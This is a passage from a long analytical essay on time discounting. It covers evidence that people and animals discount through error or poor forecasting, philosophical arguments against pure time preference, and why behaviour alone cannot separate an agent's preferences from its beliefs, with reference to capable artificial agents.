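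With α at 0.1 per year, the weight on a reward ten years away is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. If α falls to 0.05, the weight rises to 0.67. One way to halve α is to average twice as many independent simulations. An agent that began with an α of 0.1 would need about ninety times as many simulations to reach a weight of 0.9 at a hundred years. They would have to be truly independent, since running the same mistaken model ninety times doesn't help. But the agent does not have to predict chance events. If it knows the odds of rain next June, it can already estimate the average value of a June picnic as well as it needs to.

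The estimate shrinks towards the prior mean, which need not be zero. The table covers rewards ten years away and uses Gabaix and Laibson's example of a prior mean of 1. The last column is for an agent that forecasts perfectly but, because of pure time preference, gives anything ten years away half the weight.

| True value | Average estimate, α = 0.1 | Average estimate, α = 0.05 | Value under pure time preference, weight 0.50 |
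|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.00 | −0.33 | −0.50 |

From ten years away, the mediocre reward looks better than it is, and the bad outcome looks neutral. Better forecasting moves each estimate towards the truth, so the mediocre reward becomes less attractive. A pure time preference moves every value towards zero, and an experimenter might use this difference to tell the two apart. Gabaix and Laibson expect prior means to be near zero in many real cases, partly because good and bad events are both common and partly because taking one opportunity usually means giving up another.

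They illustrate the model with a driver who sees a pothole ahead. Swerving would reduce the driver's utility by 2, and hitting the hole would reduce it by 4. But most potholes are small, and hitting one causes an average loss of 1. This one is hard to see, so the driver gives a weight of only 0.1 to how it looks and 0.9 to the average. The driver's estimate of the loss is therefore 1.3 on average, which is less than the loss from swerving, so the driver carries on and hits the hole. A passenger who knew the road might think the driver didn't care what happened five seconds later.

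Unlike Sozou's agent, this one reverses its preferences as people do. It may prefer the larger, later reward when both are far off, then switch to the smaller one when that is close enough to forecast accurately. But it doesn't want to commit itself in advance, because it expects to be better informed later. Gabaix and Laibson think this could explain why so few people pay for products whose only purpose is to hold them to a plan.

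The hyperbolic shape depends on the variance growing in proportion to the delay. More generally, the as-if discount rate declines with delay whenever the variance grows at a steady or slowing pace. The model gives exponential discounting only if the variance grows exponentially, an assumption that Gabaix and Laibson call heroic.

The model predicts that people will act more patiently when they know more or think harder, and some evidence supports this. In a field study by Jeffrey Liebman and Erzo Luttmer, older workers received a leaflet explaining how much they would gain by claiming Social Security later, and their labour supply rose by four percentage points over the next year. The leaflet is unlikely to have changed how much they cared about their well-being in old age. Alex Imas and colleagues found that people divided work between an earlier and a later date more patiently if they had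 an hour to think about it first.

### Hyperbolic answers to questions without a delay

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether people's hyperbolic answers have anything to do with time. They asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and also to value what they call atemporal mirrors. In a mirror, the person gets the money immediately, but the question describes the amount awkwardly, for example as $50 "shrunk" 12 times, each time to 96 percent of its previous size. That is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60. Anyone who gives a different value is making a mistake that can cost them money, and impatience can't explain it because there is no delay.

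The answers formed nearly the same pattern in both tasks. In the mirrors, people undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. If these were answers about delay, they would suggest extreme impatience over the first few months and much less after that. With real delays, implied annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. In the mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points for every twelve rounds of shrinking, 86 percent as much.

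People who made larger mistakes in the mirrors also tended to discount delayed payments more. After controlling for the type of question, Enke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between people's answers to matching mirror and delay questions. That is in the same range as the correlation between people's answers when they are asked the same delay questions several months apart.

A separate group of 645 people answered only questions about delay. The hyperbolic pattern was much stronger in answers that they were unsure of or contradicted when asked again. In answers with neither doubt nor contradiction, impatience declined with delay only a tenth as strongly. Enke and colleagues infer that errors cause at least 90 percent of the decline. They also made the questions harder by writing $40 as (4×8/2) + (8×9/2) − 12 and giving people 25 seconds to answer. People's choices then became more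 hyperbolic, and they felt less sure of them.

These results support the view that discounting is a kind of mistake, but they do not fit either of its mechanisms, risk and poor forecasting, very well. A mirror involves no risk and no future reward to imagine. Enke and colleagues note that models such as Gabaix and Laibson's, in which the noise comes from looking ahead in time, would need some reinterpretation to account for the mirrors. People seem to find it hard to combine an amount with a number of steps. Anyone who attributes discounting to poor forecasting would have to count errors in this calculation as forecasting errors.

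### Monkeys, rats and intelligence tests

Laboratory animals can seem too impatient to feed themselves. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) gave four rhesus monkeys a standard choice between a small drink soon and a larger one up to six seconds later. The monkeys' discount functions had a k between 0.38 and 0.77 per second, so a drink lost half its value when delayed by 1.3 to 2.6 seconds.

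In the same sessions, the monkeys also played a foraging game. They could stay in a "patch" and get a drink after 0.6 seconds, but each drink was smaller than the last. Or they could leave, wait up to 12.8 seconds without a drink, and start again with a full-sized one. A steep discounter would stay much too long, because the benefit of leaving comes later. All four monkeys left far earlier than their own k predicted. A formula from foraging theory with no adjustable parameters, which maximises drink per unit of time, predicted their behaviour much better. A monkey's impatience in the choice task on a given day also did not predict how long it overstayed in the foraging game.

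Blanchard and Hayden think the monkeys misunderstood the choice task. A longer pause follows the small, quick drink, so every trial takes the same time and hurrying gains nothing. A monkey that doesn't notice the pause will think it can earn more by taking the quick drink and moving on, which is a sensible policy based on a false belief. Even in the foraging game, three of the four monkeys stayed slightly longer than was optimal when Blanchard and Hayden left out a small number of extreme visits.

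This account fits rats less well. Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, found that eight rats consistently stayed too long in patches in a similar foraging game. In one version, each round took 15 seconds, and the experimenters moved three seconds of waiting from after the sugar water to before it. The rats then left the patch sooner, even though the change did not affect how much they could get per minute. A second group of rats responded to longer pauses after the reward about as much as foraging theory predicts, so they apparently took those pauses into account.

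Kane and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no link between the two kinds of task because they used discount functions that were too simple and ignored rewards on later trials. A function with separate components for short-term and long-term rewards fitted the rats' behaviour in both. For some rats, the version fitted to foraging explained their choices in the other task just as well as one fitted to those choices directly. We would expect this consistency if the rats had a time preference, although a stable expectation of danger might produce the same behaviour.

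This view predicts that more intelligent people will discount less, and on average they do. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined 24 studies and found an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and discounting of delayed rewards. Keidel, Rramani and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, report that large studies since then have found correlations of similar strength, from about 0.17 to 0.31. The link appears with both verbal and broader tests of intelligence, and from childhood onwards.

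A correlation of −0.23 means that differences in intelligence account for about 5 percent of the variation in discounting. The true correlation is probably stronger, because people's measured discount rates are not very stable from one test to the next. But even if it were twice as strong, intelligence would account for only about a fifth of the variation.

The reason for the correlation is also unclear. Better forecasting may explain it, but Keidel and colleagues give more attention to working memory and executive function, the abilities people use to keep a goal in mind and override impulses. In a study of 99 people, intelligence no longer predicted discounting once the researchers accounted for executive function and a disposition to think about the future. People with more education and higher incomes also discount less, and someone with savings has less reason to want $50 today. We can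 infer little from these findings about an agent far outside the human range.

Keidel and colleagues describe two samples, of 48 and 154 people, in which those with more vivid mental imagery discounted more. Four weeks of training in visualisation also raised discount rates slightly compared with training in relaxation. Vivid imagination might make an immediate reward more tempting as well as a later one. These results make Pigou's telescope metaphor less convincing, at least if a better telescope means a brighter picture of the future. Gabaix and Laibson's model could survive them, because vivid imagination is not the same as accurate forecasting.

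### What remains without ignorance and danger

The strongest evidence for the view concerns the shape of people's discount functions much more than the level of their discount rates. Enke and colleagues told participants in the main delay task to assume that they would certainly be paid. Those who were confident of their answers still discounted, almost exponentially. The experimenters set the shrinkage in the mirrors at 4 percent per step to match the monthly discounting they had estimated for real delays. Over twelve months, that compounds to a loss of 39 percent.

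The experimenters also fitted a standard model with two parameters, one for any extra appeal of immediate rewards and one for steady discounting. In the mirrors, people's errors lowered the estimate of the first parameter to 0.85, when the correct value was 1. The estimate of the second was 0.96, exactly the value the experimenters had built in. With real delays, too, the estimate of steady discounting was much the same whether or not people were sure of their answers. Removing the errors would make the discount rate constant, but it would still be steep.

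Better calculation could make people less patient about the distant future. When $50 is shrunk 84 times, the correct result is $1.62, but participants gave substantially higher answers. When the question was about real delays, people who doubted their answers gave more weight to payments many months away than confident people did. Someone who calculated perfectly with the same monthly rate would value a payment in seven years less than the average participant did.

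The remaining 39 percent is not necessarily pure time preference. Participants may have preferred earlier payment because they could invest the money or pay off debts, or because they expected to be richer later, and some may have doubted that the later payment was free of risk. Enke and colleagues do not take a position on whether choices about money measure time preference. They did find one modest effect that looks more like a real preference for the present than a result of errors. When both payments were four or six months further away, implied annual impatience dropped by about 4 percentage points. The corresponding change in the mirrors was in the opposite direction, and people's doubts about their answers did not predict the size of the effect.

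Gabaix and Laibson say that their mechanism coexists with ordinary discounting, which they left out of the model to isolate the effect of poor foresight. With ordinary discounting added back and a prior mean of zero, an agent with pure time preference δ and noisy forecasts gives a reward t years away an average weight of e^(−δt)/(1 + αt). If δ is 2 percent a year, the weight at ten years is 0.41 when α is 0.1 and 0.55 when α is 0.05. Even with perfect forecasts it is only 0.82. The model proves that a patient agent can look impatient, which is a good reason to distrust measured discount rates. But because the model assumes that agents are patient, it cannot show that people who look impatient are really patient.

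The original cause of discounting may also differ from what sustains it now. Dasgupta and Maskin think that evolution gave animals urges suited to the average situation they faced, so that a bird doesn't need to work out the odds of crows each time. These urges can mislead an animal in an unusual situation. If a bird in a safe laboratory would still want its food early even if it knew that no crow could get in, then danger explains how the bird became impatient, but its impatience is now a pure time preference. Human impatience might have the same history. Discounting will disappear as an agent becomes safer and better informed only if the agent works out its discounting afresh from its current beliefs.

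Some artificial agents, such as a chess program whose only goal is to win, may discount only because of risk and poor forecasting. But a designer can write a discount factor δ into an agent's goal, and studies of students and monkeys give no reason to think that better forecasting would remove it. Ruling out a highly capable but impatient agent would require an argument against pure time preference itself.

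## The view that rational agents would give up pure time preference

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to care less about an outcome merely because it is later. If they are right, an agent that reasoned well enough might give up its pure time preference, which better forecasting alone would not remove. The orthogonality thesis would then fail for this one feature of an agent's values. A superintelligence could still want paperclips, but it could not prefer getting them soon to having more of them in the end.

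The idea is much older than the debate about machines. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, describes a formula that the economist William Stanley Jevons published in 1871. Jevons thought that someone spreading a stock of goods over several dates gets the most from it when v × p × q is the same at every date. Here v is the value of a little more consumption at that date, p is the probability of getting it, and q is the weight the person gives to a pleasure then compared with the same pleasure now. Jevons thought p belonged in the calculation, but he considered q a failing that "a being of perfect good sense and foresight" would leave out.

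A capable agent has foresight by definition. Whether it must also have good sense, if that includes indifference to timing, is harder to establish.

### The arbitrariness argument

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, a survey of the philosophical debate, sets out the main argument in roughly these steps:

1. A rational agent's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences.
2. Whether an experience comes sooner or later is an arbitrary difference.
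3. The preferences of an agent with a pure time preference depend on that difference.
4. So pure time preference is irrational.

A difference is arbitrary in this sense if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. The first premise doesn't imply that people who prefer chocolate to vanilla are irrational, because they enjoy chocolate more and enjoyment is a reason. It does seem to imply that Podgorski's character Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays, is irrational. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, although pain feels the same to him on both days. Anyone who finds this irrational but accepts pure time preference has to explain why "it's later" is a better reason than "it's a Monday".

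Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, uses a more ordinary case. A researcher offers you one cookie now or two tomorrow, and you take the one. Greene has no objection if you do this because you suspect that the researcher is lying or that the cookies will go stale. But if you do it partly just because you get to eat sooner, Greene thinks your preference is irrational, because it makes your life worse in expectation by your own standards.

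Whether an agent does worse "by your own lights" depends on what it aims to maximize. Suppose an agent with a δ of 5 percent a year can have 7 units of value now or 10 in ten years. It values the later option at 6.1, so it takes the 7. Greene would say that it has knowingly wasted 3 units. The agent could answer that it aimed to maximize the discounted total, not the undiscounted one, and did better by that standard.

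Podgorski finds a similar weakness in arguments from prudence, which start from the claim that rational agents must prefer whatever is in their overall interest. That claim is too strong, since people who make sacrifices for others aren't irrational. A weaker claim, that agents must care about their own interest to some degree, leaves them free to care about timing as well. Ruling that out would require another argument, and the arbitrariness argument is the obvious candidate.

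### One person now for 168 in a century

Greene and Podgorski are mainly concerned with a person's own pleasures and pains. Discounting looks worse when other people suffer the consequences. In their 1992 essay *Against the Social Discount Rate*, the economist Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. People far away may be harder to help, but nobody proposes discounting their suffering by some percentage per mile.

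Yudkowsky, who wanted machines to have a zero discount rate, makes the same case more bluntly. He distinguishes a discount rate in an agent's pure preferences from the apparent discounting that comes from inflation, returns on other investments, and catastrophes that might destroy resources or the people who would use them. He does not object to the second kind, or to government bonds, but he rejects the idea that clean water for a poor family in 2008 is fundamentally 5 percent more important than clean water for a similar family in 2009. He considers this discrimination, no better than favouring one race over another.

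Pure time preference compounds, so if an outcome loses 5 percent of its remaining weight every year, its weight after a century is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0059. An agent with that rate would spare one person from torture today even if it meant the torture of 168 people in a hundred years. After 4,490 years, one person today counts as much as a googol (10^100) people. A civilisation that filled the Milky Way 100,000 years from now would have a weight of about 10^(−2,227) relative to today's Earth. A lower rate only delays this effect. At the 0.5 percent that HM Treasury used for pure time preference, one person now is worth 1.65 people in a century, but about 150 in a thousand years.

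Yudkowsky also applies the discount rate to the past. At 5 percent a year, one person in 1600 counts for as much as 1,226,786,652 people in 2008. Someone with that rate should be willing to burn all of those people in 2008 alive to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600. He credits Carl Shulman with the related argument that an AI with a 5 percent rate would have an almost unlimited incentive to spend its resources on trying to travel into the past.

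These two arguments work only against an agent whose discount function extends into the past, giving past dates weights above 1. A machine might have such a function if its designers wrote a formula that covered every date in history. But D(t) could also apply only from the present onwards, or fall in both directions from the present. Callender notes that people tend to value an experience less once it is over. An agent like that has no special concern for Bruno, but it must treat the present as the most important moment. Yudkowsky suspects that people accept this only because they occupy that moment for now.

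He is just as critical of designers who avoid the mathematics of an infinite future by making a machine ignore everything after a thousand years. The machine would not avoid an action that made the galaxy explode in year 1,001. It might be a little safer if its goal were to satisfy people's wishes during those thousand years, because people in year 999 would presumably not want to live in a galaxy that was about to explode. But this would help only if they knew about the explosion, and the machine would itself give no weight to anyone born after that period.

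Moral philosophers broadly agree that pure time preference should be zero when other people's wellbeing is at stake. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen suggests that they have overlooked partiality. Most people think a parent may favour their own child over a stranger, and Mogensen argues that a generation may be partial in a similar way. It is unclear how this argument would apply to artificial agents, because it is not obvious which generation they would belong to.

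The usual defence of discounting one's own future is that people will probably share fewer memories, plans and values with their self in forty years than with their self next week, and so perhaps should care less about the more distant one. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, calls this roughly the best justification available, but argues that its standard version supports only a form of discounting that others could exploit.

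Podgorski tests the idea on a patient called Jekyll, who needs a painful operation next week and also has to take a pill that will suppress his memories and change his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it under the pill's effects. If weak psychological connections justified discounting, Jekyll would have a reason to choose the two-hour operation. Podgorski thinks he should obviously choose the one-hour operation. Even if this defence of discounting succeeded, it would justify discounting only for psychological change, so an artificial agent that kept its memories and values intact would have no such reason to discount.

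Neither discussion covers an agent that wants paperclips. If it prefers ten paperclips today to twelve next year, it isn't neglecting its future self or discriminating against any person. The charge of unfairness therefore doesn't apply, and the case against this agent's δ depends entirely on the general claim that preferences must not be arbitrary.

### Whether reason can judge a preference

David Hume would have rejected the view that rational agents would give up pure time preference. He held that we can use reason to correct our beliefs and find means to our ends, but that a desire involving no false belief cannot be contrary to reason. In his example, someone who would let the whole world perish to avoid a scratched finger is not being irrational. If Hume was right, an agent that understands its options and still takes 7 units now over 10 in ten years has made no mistake.

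Followers of Hume can still criticise preferences that conflict with one another. If I prefer apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples, my preferences are irrational whatever my reasons for them. Philosophers call the rule against such conflicts a structural requirement of rationality, and distinguish it from the substantive requirement that each preference have a good reason behind it. An agent with a constant δ can satisfy every ordinary structural requirement, although a hyperbolic discounter may not, because its preferences can reverse over time. The arbitrariness argument therefore depends on a substantive requirement.

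Podgorski points out that one need not agree with Hume to resist the argument. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson think some grounds for a preference are neutral, meaning that reason neither supports nor forbids acting on them. Callender accepts this and gives the example of someone whose opera ticket is equally good this month or next, and who feels like going this month. That seems perfectly reasonable. But the opera-goer is only breaking a tie, whereas an agent with a δ of 5 percent gives up 10 units for 7. A consideration could be a harmless way to break a tie but still be a bad reason to accept a loss.

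Another possibility is that desires create reasons. Garfield wants to avoid pain on Mondays, so an operation on Tuesday satisfies one of his desires, and on some theories of wellbeing that makes it better for him. An impatient agent's desire for early rewards would justify itself in the same way. To answer this objection, a defender of the arbitrariness argument has to hold that rational preferences must correspond to what is valuable, and that what is valuable doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Many philosophers reject at least one of these claims. Parfit thought cases like Garfield's were so clearly irrational that they counted against any theory that implied they were rational.

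Callender's main objection is to the idea of a *pure* time preference. In the actual world, people age, they know they will die, and entropy increases. We can remove these facts only by imagining a world very unlike ours, and Callender doubts that anyone could learn how to discount in this world from a verdict about that one. He suggests thinking of time more as we think of space. People care how far they live from a rubbish dump, but economists don't look for a rate of pure spatial preference separate from concerns such as smells and roads. Cowen and Parfit would agree about space but draw the opposite conclusion about time.

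Greene replies that the argument was never limited to pure cases. Suppose someone chooses a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and also because it is more likely to give them food poisoning. The second reason is a bad one even if nobody has ever chosen a restaurant for that reason alone. Similarly, nearness can be a bad reason even when it is only one of several influences on a choice. Smartt (2022) also argues that Callender gives too little reason to abandon the arbitrariness argument. Greene concedes, however, that experiments have not proved that nearness itself influences people.

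Rizzo and Whitman, who defend economists' tolerance of discounting, go further than Callender. They write that people compare meals, films and evenings with friends, never quantities of abstract utility, so a rate of time preference that applies directly to utility is "a chimera". They regard concern for one's distant future self as a matter of ethical values, not rationality.

These objections are more convincing for people than for machines. Designers who write a goal as a sum of terms D(t) × u(t) have already separated timing from everything else and can read off δ. A machine that did not age and had reduced its hazard almost to zero would be fairly close to the "pure" world that Callender finds too remote to matter, so whether its remaining impatience was reasonable would be a practical question.

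According to Greene, whether pure time preference is irrational depends on whether we can ever criticise a preference for its content, rather than only for its inconsistency with other preferences. If we can, preferring less because it comes sooner is as open to criticism as any other preference. If we can't, we should permit hyperbolic discounting too, because there is little reason why an agent free to choose any discount rate must stick to one. Greene has least sympathy for the usual position in economics, which allows any rate as long as it is constant.

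### Axioms that require impatience

Two theorems from the 1960s make time neutrality harder to maintain. Both are about streams, which are infinite lists of the value of what happens in each period.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, supposed that an agent gives every stream a numerical score, and that the scores meet some mild-looking conditions. The scores are continuous, so a small change to a stream changes its score only slightly. The agent is sensitive to what happens, its ranking of options for some periods does not depend on what happens in others, and there is a best stream and a worst one. The ranking is also stationary. If two streams have the same first period, deleting that period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change how the agent ranks them. Koopmans proved that these conditions together imply a preference for early rewards,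 at least for broad classes of streams, even though none of them explicitly includes one.

A simple case shows where the impatience comes from. Suppose a stream's score V is the value of its first period plus β times the score of the rest, and the stream is worth 1 in every period. Deleting the first period leaves the same stream, so V = 1 + βV. If β is 0.99, V is 100. If β is 1, V has to equal 1 + V, which no finite number does. If β is 2, V is −1, which ranks an endless series of good periods below an endless series of zeros. Only a β below 1 gives a sensible answer, and such a β is a discount factor. Reinforcement learning engineers set their discount factor γ below 1 partly to avoid the same infinite total.

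Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, explored what several sets of axioms imply about impatience. The best-known result is a conflict between continuity and equal treatment of periods, where equal treatment means that swapping the outcomes of two periods makes a stream neither better nor worse. One version of the proof is short:

1. Take a stream with one good day, on day 1, and nothing afterwards. By equal treatment, it would be just as good if the good day came on day 2, or on day one million.
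2. As the good day moves further away, the stream matches an empty one for longer and longer before it differs.
3. Suppose continuity means that whatever holds for all these streams also holds for the stream they approach. Each is at least as good as the original, so the empty stream must be too.
4. But a good day on day 1 is better than no good day at all.

Step 3 is the weak point because treating two streams as close when they agree for a long time at the start already assumes that the very distant future hardly matters. A time-neutral agent has no reason to accept that. Diamond also used another measure of closeness, the largest difference between two streams in any single period. This measure gives early periods no extra weight, but the conflict still arises, by a longer argument.

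Giving up stationarity would not help, since Diamond's conflict does not depend on it. Stationarity is not very compelling anyway. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* gives the example of someone who prefers three dinners of fish, vegetables, fish to vegetables, fish, vegetables, but not if they also had fish the night before. The paper also derives stationarity from a strict form of time neutrality, so a time-neutral agent may be the least able to reject it.

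Such an agent would most naturally drop the continuity axiom, along with the requirement that every stream have a score. It can instead compare running totals and rank one stream above another if its total eventually gets ahead by some fixed amount and stays at least that far ahead. This rule treats all periods equally and is stationary, but it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, if one stream runs 1, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, and the other runs 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, the lead switches every period forever.

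Even when an agent can rank its options, there may be no best one. Greene's only reservation about a zero rate comes from what Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". For example, an immortal agent might have a bottle of wine that keeps improving and is worth 10t/(1 + t) units if opened after t years. The value climbs towards 10 without reaching it. A time-neutral agent would always do better by waiting another year, so it never drinks the wine. With a δ of 0.1 percent a year, it would open the bottle after about 31 years and enjoy 9.7 units. Greene might allow a very slight bias towards the present, but only for agents that live for ever.

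A hazard of 0.1 percent a year would have the same effect as that δ, so an agent that might die can be time-neutral and still drink its wine. The difficulty appears as greater capability pushes the hazard towards zero. The agents that should be the most patient, according to the arbitrariness argument, therefore have the best justification for a little impatience. But any positive δ would be enough in the wine example, and Koopmans' theorem does not support a rate of 5 percent over a rate of one part in a billion.

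### From accepting the argument to losing the preference

Suppose the arbitrariness argument is sound. A capable agent would have little trouble finding it, since philosophers have published versions of it for well over a century. But the agent might not accept the argument. False beliefs about the weather lead to bad forecasts, which an agent can learn from, but believing that timing matters in itself doesn't make any forecast wrong. Still, a superintelligence that could reason about everything else could presumably follow this four-step argument too.

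A machine might also agree with every step of the argument and remain impatient, like Dung's superintelligent ethicist. It could grant that discounting future people is wrong, explain why better than Yudkowsky does, and go on discounting them. It would understand morality roughly as an atheist scholar understands canon law, without feeling bound by it. Similarly, a person or machine could correctly believe that discounting their own future is irrational and have no wish to act on that belief.

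Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they have a reason to do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. If so, an agent that accepted the argument against pure time preference would have some motivation to be temporally neutral. But this motivation would eliminate δ only if it outweighed the agent's impatience, and strong impatience might override it, just as Bostrom thinks strong desires could override any beliefs that motivate by themselves.

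An agent might happen to want its preferences to be justified. Many people seem to want this, and designers could try to build it into a machine. Better reasoning could then make that machine more patient, but the cause would be a value it already had, which an equally capable machine might lack. Someone watching the first machine improve might wrongly conclude that intelligence leads to patience.

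Greater capability would remove δ from every agent by this route only if three claims were true. The first is that rationality requires an agent's final preferences to respond to reasons that don't depend on what it wants, and the second is that mere timing is not one of those reasons. Both are serious positions with able defenders. The third is that an agent can't become very good at prediction and planning without being moved by such reasons strongly enough to override a settled preference. The arbitrariness argument doesn't establish this third claim. If a rational agent is defined as one that responds to reasons in this way, then rational agents would give up pure time preference, but a highly capable agent might not be rational in that sense.

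## The view that behaviour cannot separate preference from belief

An agent that gives a reward a hundred steps away a weight of 0.37 may care less about distant rewards, or it may care about them fully but doubt that it will survive to collect this one. The arguments for and against pure time preference assume that these cases can be distinguished. A critic can argue that the agent would behave the same way in both, and that an observer has only its behaviour to go on. If so, nobody could tell from an agent's choices whether it has a pure time preference, or predict from them how much it would discount once it became safer and better informed.

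### Two processes that give every policy the same value

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives the most precise version of this argument. It compares two copies of a decision process, a description of the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, where those actions lead and what rewards they bring. In the safe copy, the agent cannot die, but it multiplies any reward t steps away by γ^t. In the dangerous copy, the agent gives every reward full weight but has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step, after which it collects nothing.

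For any policy, let r_t be the average reward at step t if nothing kills the agent. In the safe copy, that reward adds γ^t × r_t to the policy's value. In the dangerous copy, the agent survives to step t with probability γ^t, so the reward adds the same amount. Since this holds at every step, the policy has the same value in both copies.

A discount factor of 0.99 can mean that an agent believes it has a 1 percent chance of termination per step, or that its concern for the future falls by 1 percent per step. Counting how many agents are terminated would reveal the real hazard, not the one the agents believe in. The agents' mistakes would not distinguish the two cases either. Many models of imperfect agents assume that an agent makes a mistake less often when it loses more value by it, and any given mistake loses the same value in both cases.

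The equivalence also holds when the agent is unsure how large the hazard is. Suppose the hazard is drawn at random at the start of each run and the agent does not know its value. The matching discount function is then the agent's chance of surviving to each step, averaged over the possible hazards. The table shows three beliefs about the hazard, each with an average of 1 percent per step.

| Belief about the hazard | Matching discount function | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 500 steps |
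|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1% | e^(−0.01t) | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2% | (1 − e^(−0.02t))/(0.02t) | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Exponential distribution with mean 1% | 1/(1 + 0.01t) | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The last row is Sozou's hyperbolic case. Fedus and colleagues used it to replace a hazard with a discount function in practice. Their agent chose between paths, where path i was i² steps long and ended in a reward of i. They trained the agent without danger but with hyperbolic discounting at k = 0.05, then compared its estimates with each path's true value to an agent that did not discount but might die on the way. For example, the 16-step path is worth 4/(1 + 0.05 × 16), or about 2.2, on either calculation. The estimates were almost exact, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best exponential discount function they tried.

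Economists had already met the same problem in models of saving. Halevy (2005) explains in *Diminishing Impatience* that the risk of death and pure time preference enter these models symmetrically. An outside observer can therefore measure only their total.

Often an observer can't measure even that. If one course of action is best in both the short run and the long run, an agent will choose it whatever its discount function. Fedus and colleagues also trained agents on 19 Atari games and found no significant difference in performance between those that acted on hyperbolic values and similar ones that acted on exponential values.

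### Beliefs and values in general

The problem of separating preference from belief arises throughout decision theory, and discounting is a special case of it. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to work out a person's beliefs from their choices between bets. Someone who would rather win £10 if it rains than £10 if it doesn't presumably thinks rain more likely. But this inference assumes that £10 is worth the same to them whether or not it rains.

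*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the example of a woman who privately thinks her sick husband has a 10 percent chance of recovering. Money would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. When she chooses between bets, she weights a pound by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 if he recovers and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if he doesn't. The ratio is one to three, so she bets exactly like someone who thinks he has a 25 percent chance and values money equally either way.

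This works for any belief. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that an observer can replace the agent's real probabilities with any others that rule out neither outcome, then adjust the utilities so that every choice stays the same. To replace an event's real probability μ with μ′, the observer multiplies the utilities if the event happens by μ/μ′ and the utilities if it does not by (1 − μ)/(1 − μ′). Observers can avoid this problem by assuming that utility does not depend on the state. For discounting, the corresponding assumption is that utility does not depend on the date, which means assuming there is no pure time preference.

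Savage assumes that agents choose sensibly given what they believe and want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function, which represents what it wants, combined with a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the agent's biases and limitations. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is suitably chosen, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

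Suppose a machine never does anything for the sake of a result more than 50 steps away. It might plan perfectly but not care what happens after step 50, or it might care about every step equally but only be able to plan 50 steps ahead. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) even lists such a cut-off among its discount functions, under the name "bounded planning". There are odder explanations too. The machine might want nothing at all, or it might want the opposite of what it appears to want and be perfectly bad at getting it.

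Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the odd explanations can't be dismissed as too complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Adding that the agent wants nothing takes only a few extra lines in a program that already describes its behaviour. The explanation in which the agent has the opposite wants and plans against them is about as short as the sensible one. More observation doesn't help, since they already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. They conclude that observers have to bring their own assumptions about what counts as a mistake, as people seem to do when they judge one another.

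It can be hard to learn what an agent wants even when the observer knows how it discounts future rewards. Skalse and Abate study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an agent's reward function from its actions. They prove that if the agent discounts non-exponentially, even unlimited data on its behaviour will generally not reveal enough about its rewards to identify its best policy.

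### What an observer can vary

The equivalence between hazard and discounting holds for an agent that faces one fixed hazard, cannot affect it and never revises its beliefs about it. Dewanto and Gallagher note that reading 1 − γ as a chance of termination requires that termination not depend on what the agent does, as when a storm destroys a robot's engine. If the robot could take shelter, one fixed γ would no longer describe its situation. An experimenter can therefore change the hazard, or the agent's power over it, and see whether the discounting changes too.

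Some formal results support this approach. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that get a bonus for keeping their choices somewhat random. Such an agent's reward function cannot be determined from its behaviour in a single environment, but an observer who sees it pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can work out the rewards up to a constant. The observer still has to know how the agent plans, so this does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann. The tests below likewise assume that the agent plans competently, weighs outcomes by their probability and believes what the experimenter tells it.

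The table gives predictions for three agents that each discount for only one reason. The last two rows belong to one test, which concerns agents whose discounting looks hyperbolic.

| What the experimenter does | Pure time preference | Doubt about survival | Poor forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the hazard is now zero | Discounts as before | Stops discounting | Discounts as before |
| Offers to remove the hazard for a price | Refuses | Buys | Refuses |
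| Explains accurately what the later outcome is worth | Discounts as before | Discounts as before | Stops discounting |
| Lets time pass | May abandon its plan | Keeps its plan | May abandon its plan |
| Offers to bind it to its plan | Buys, if it foresees abandoning the plan | Refuses | Refuses |

### Changing the stated hazard

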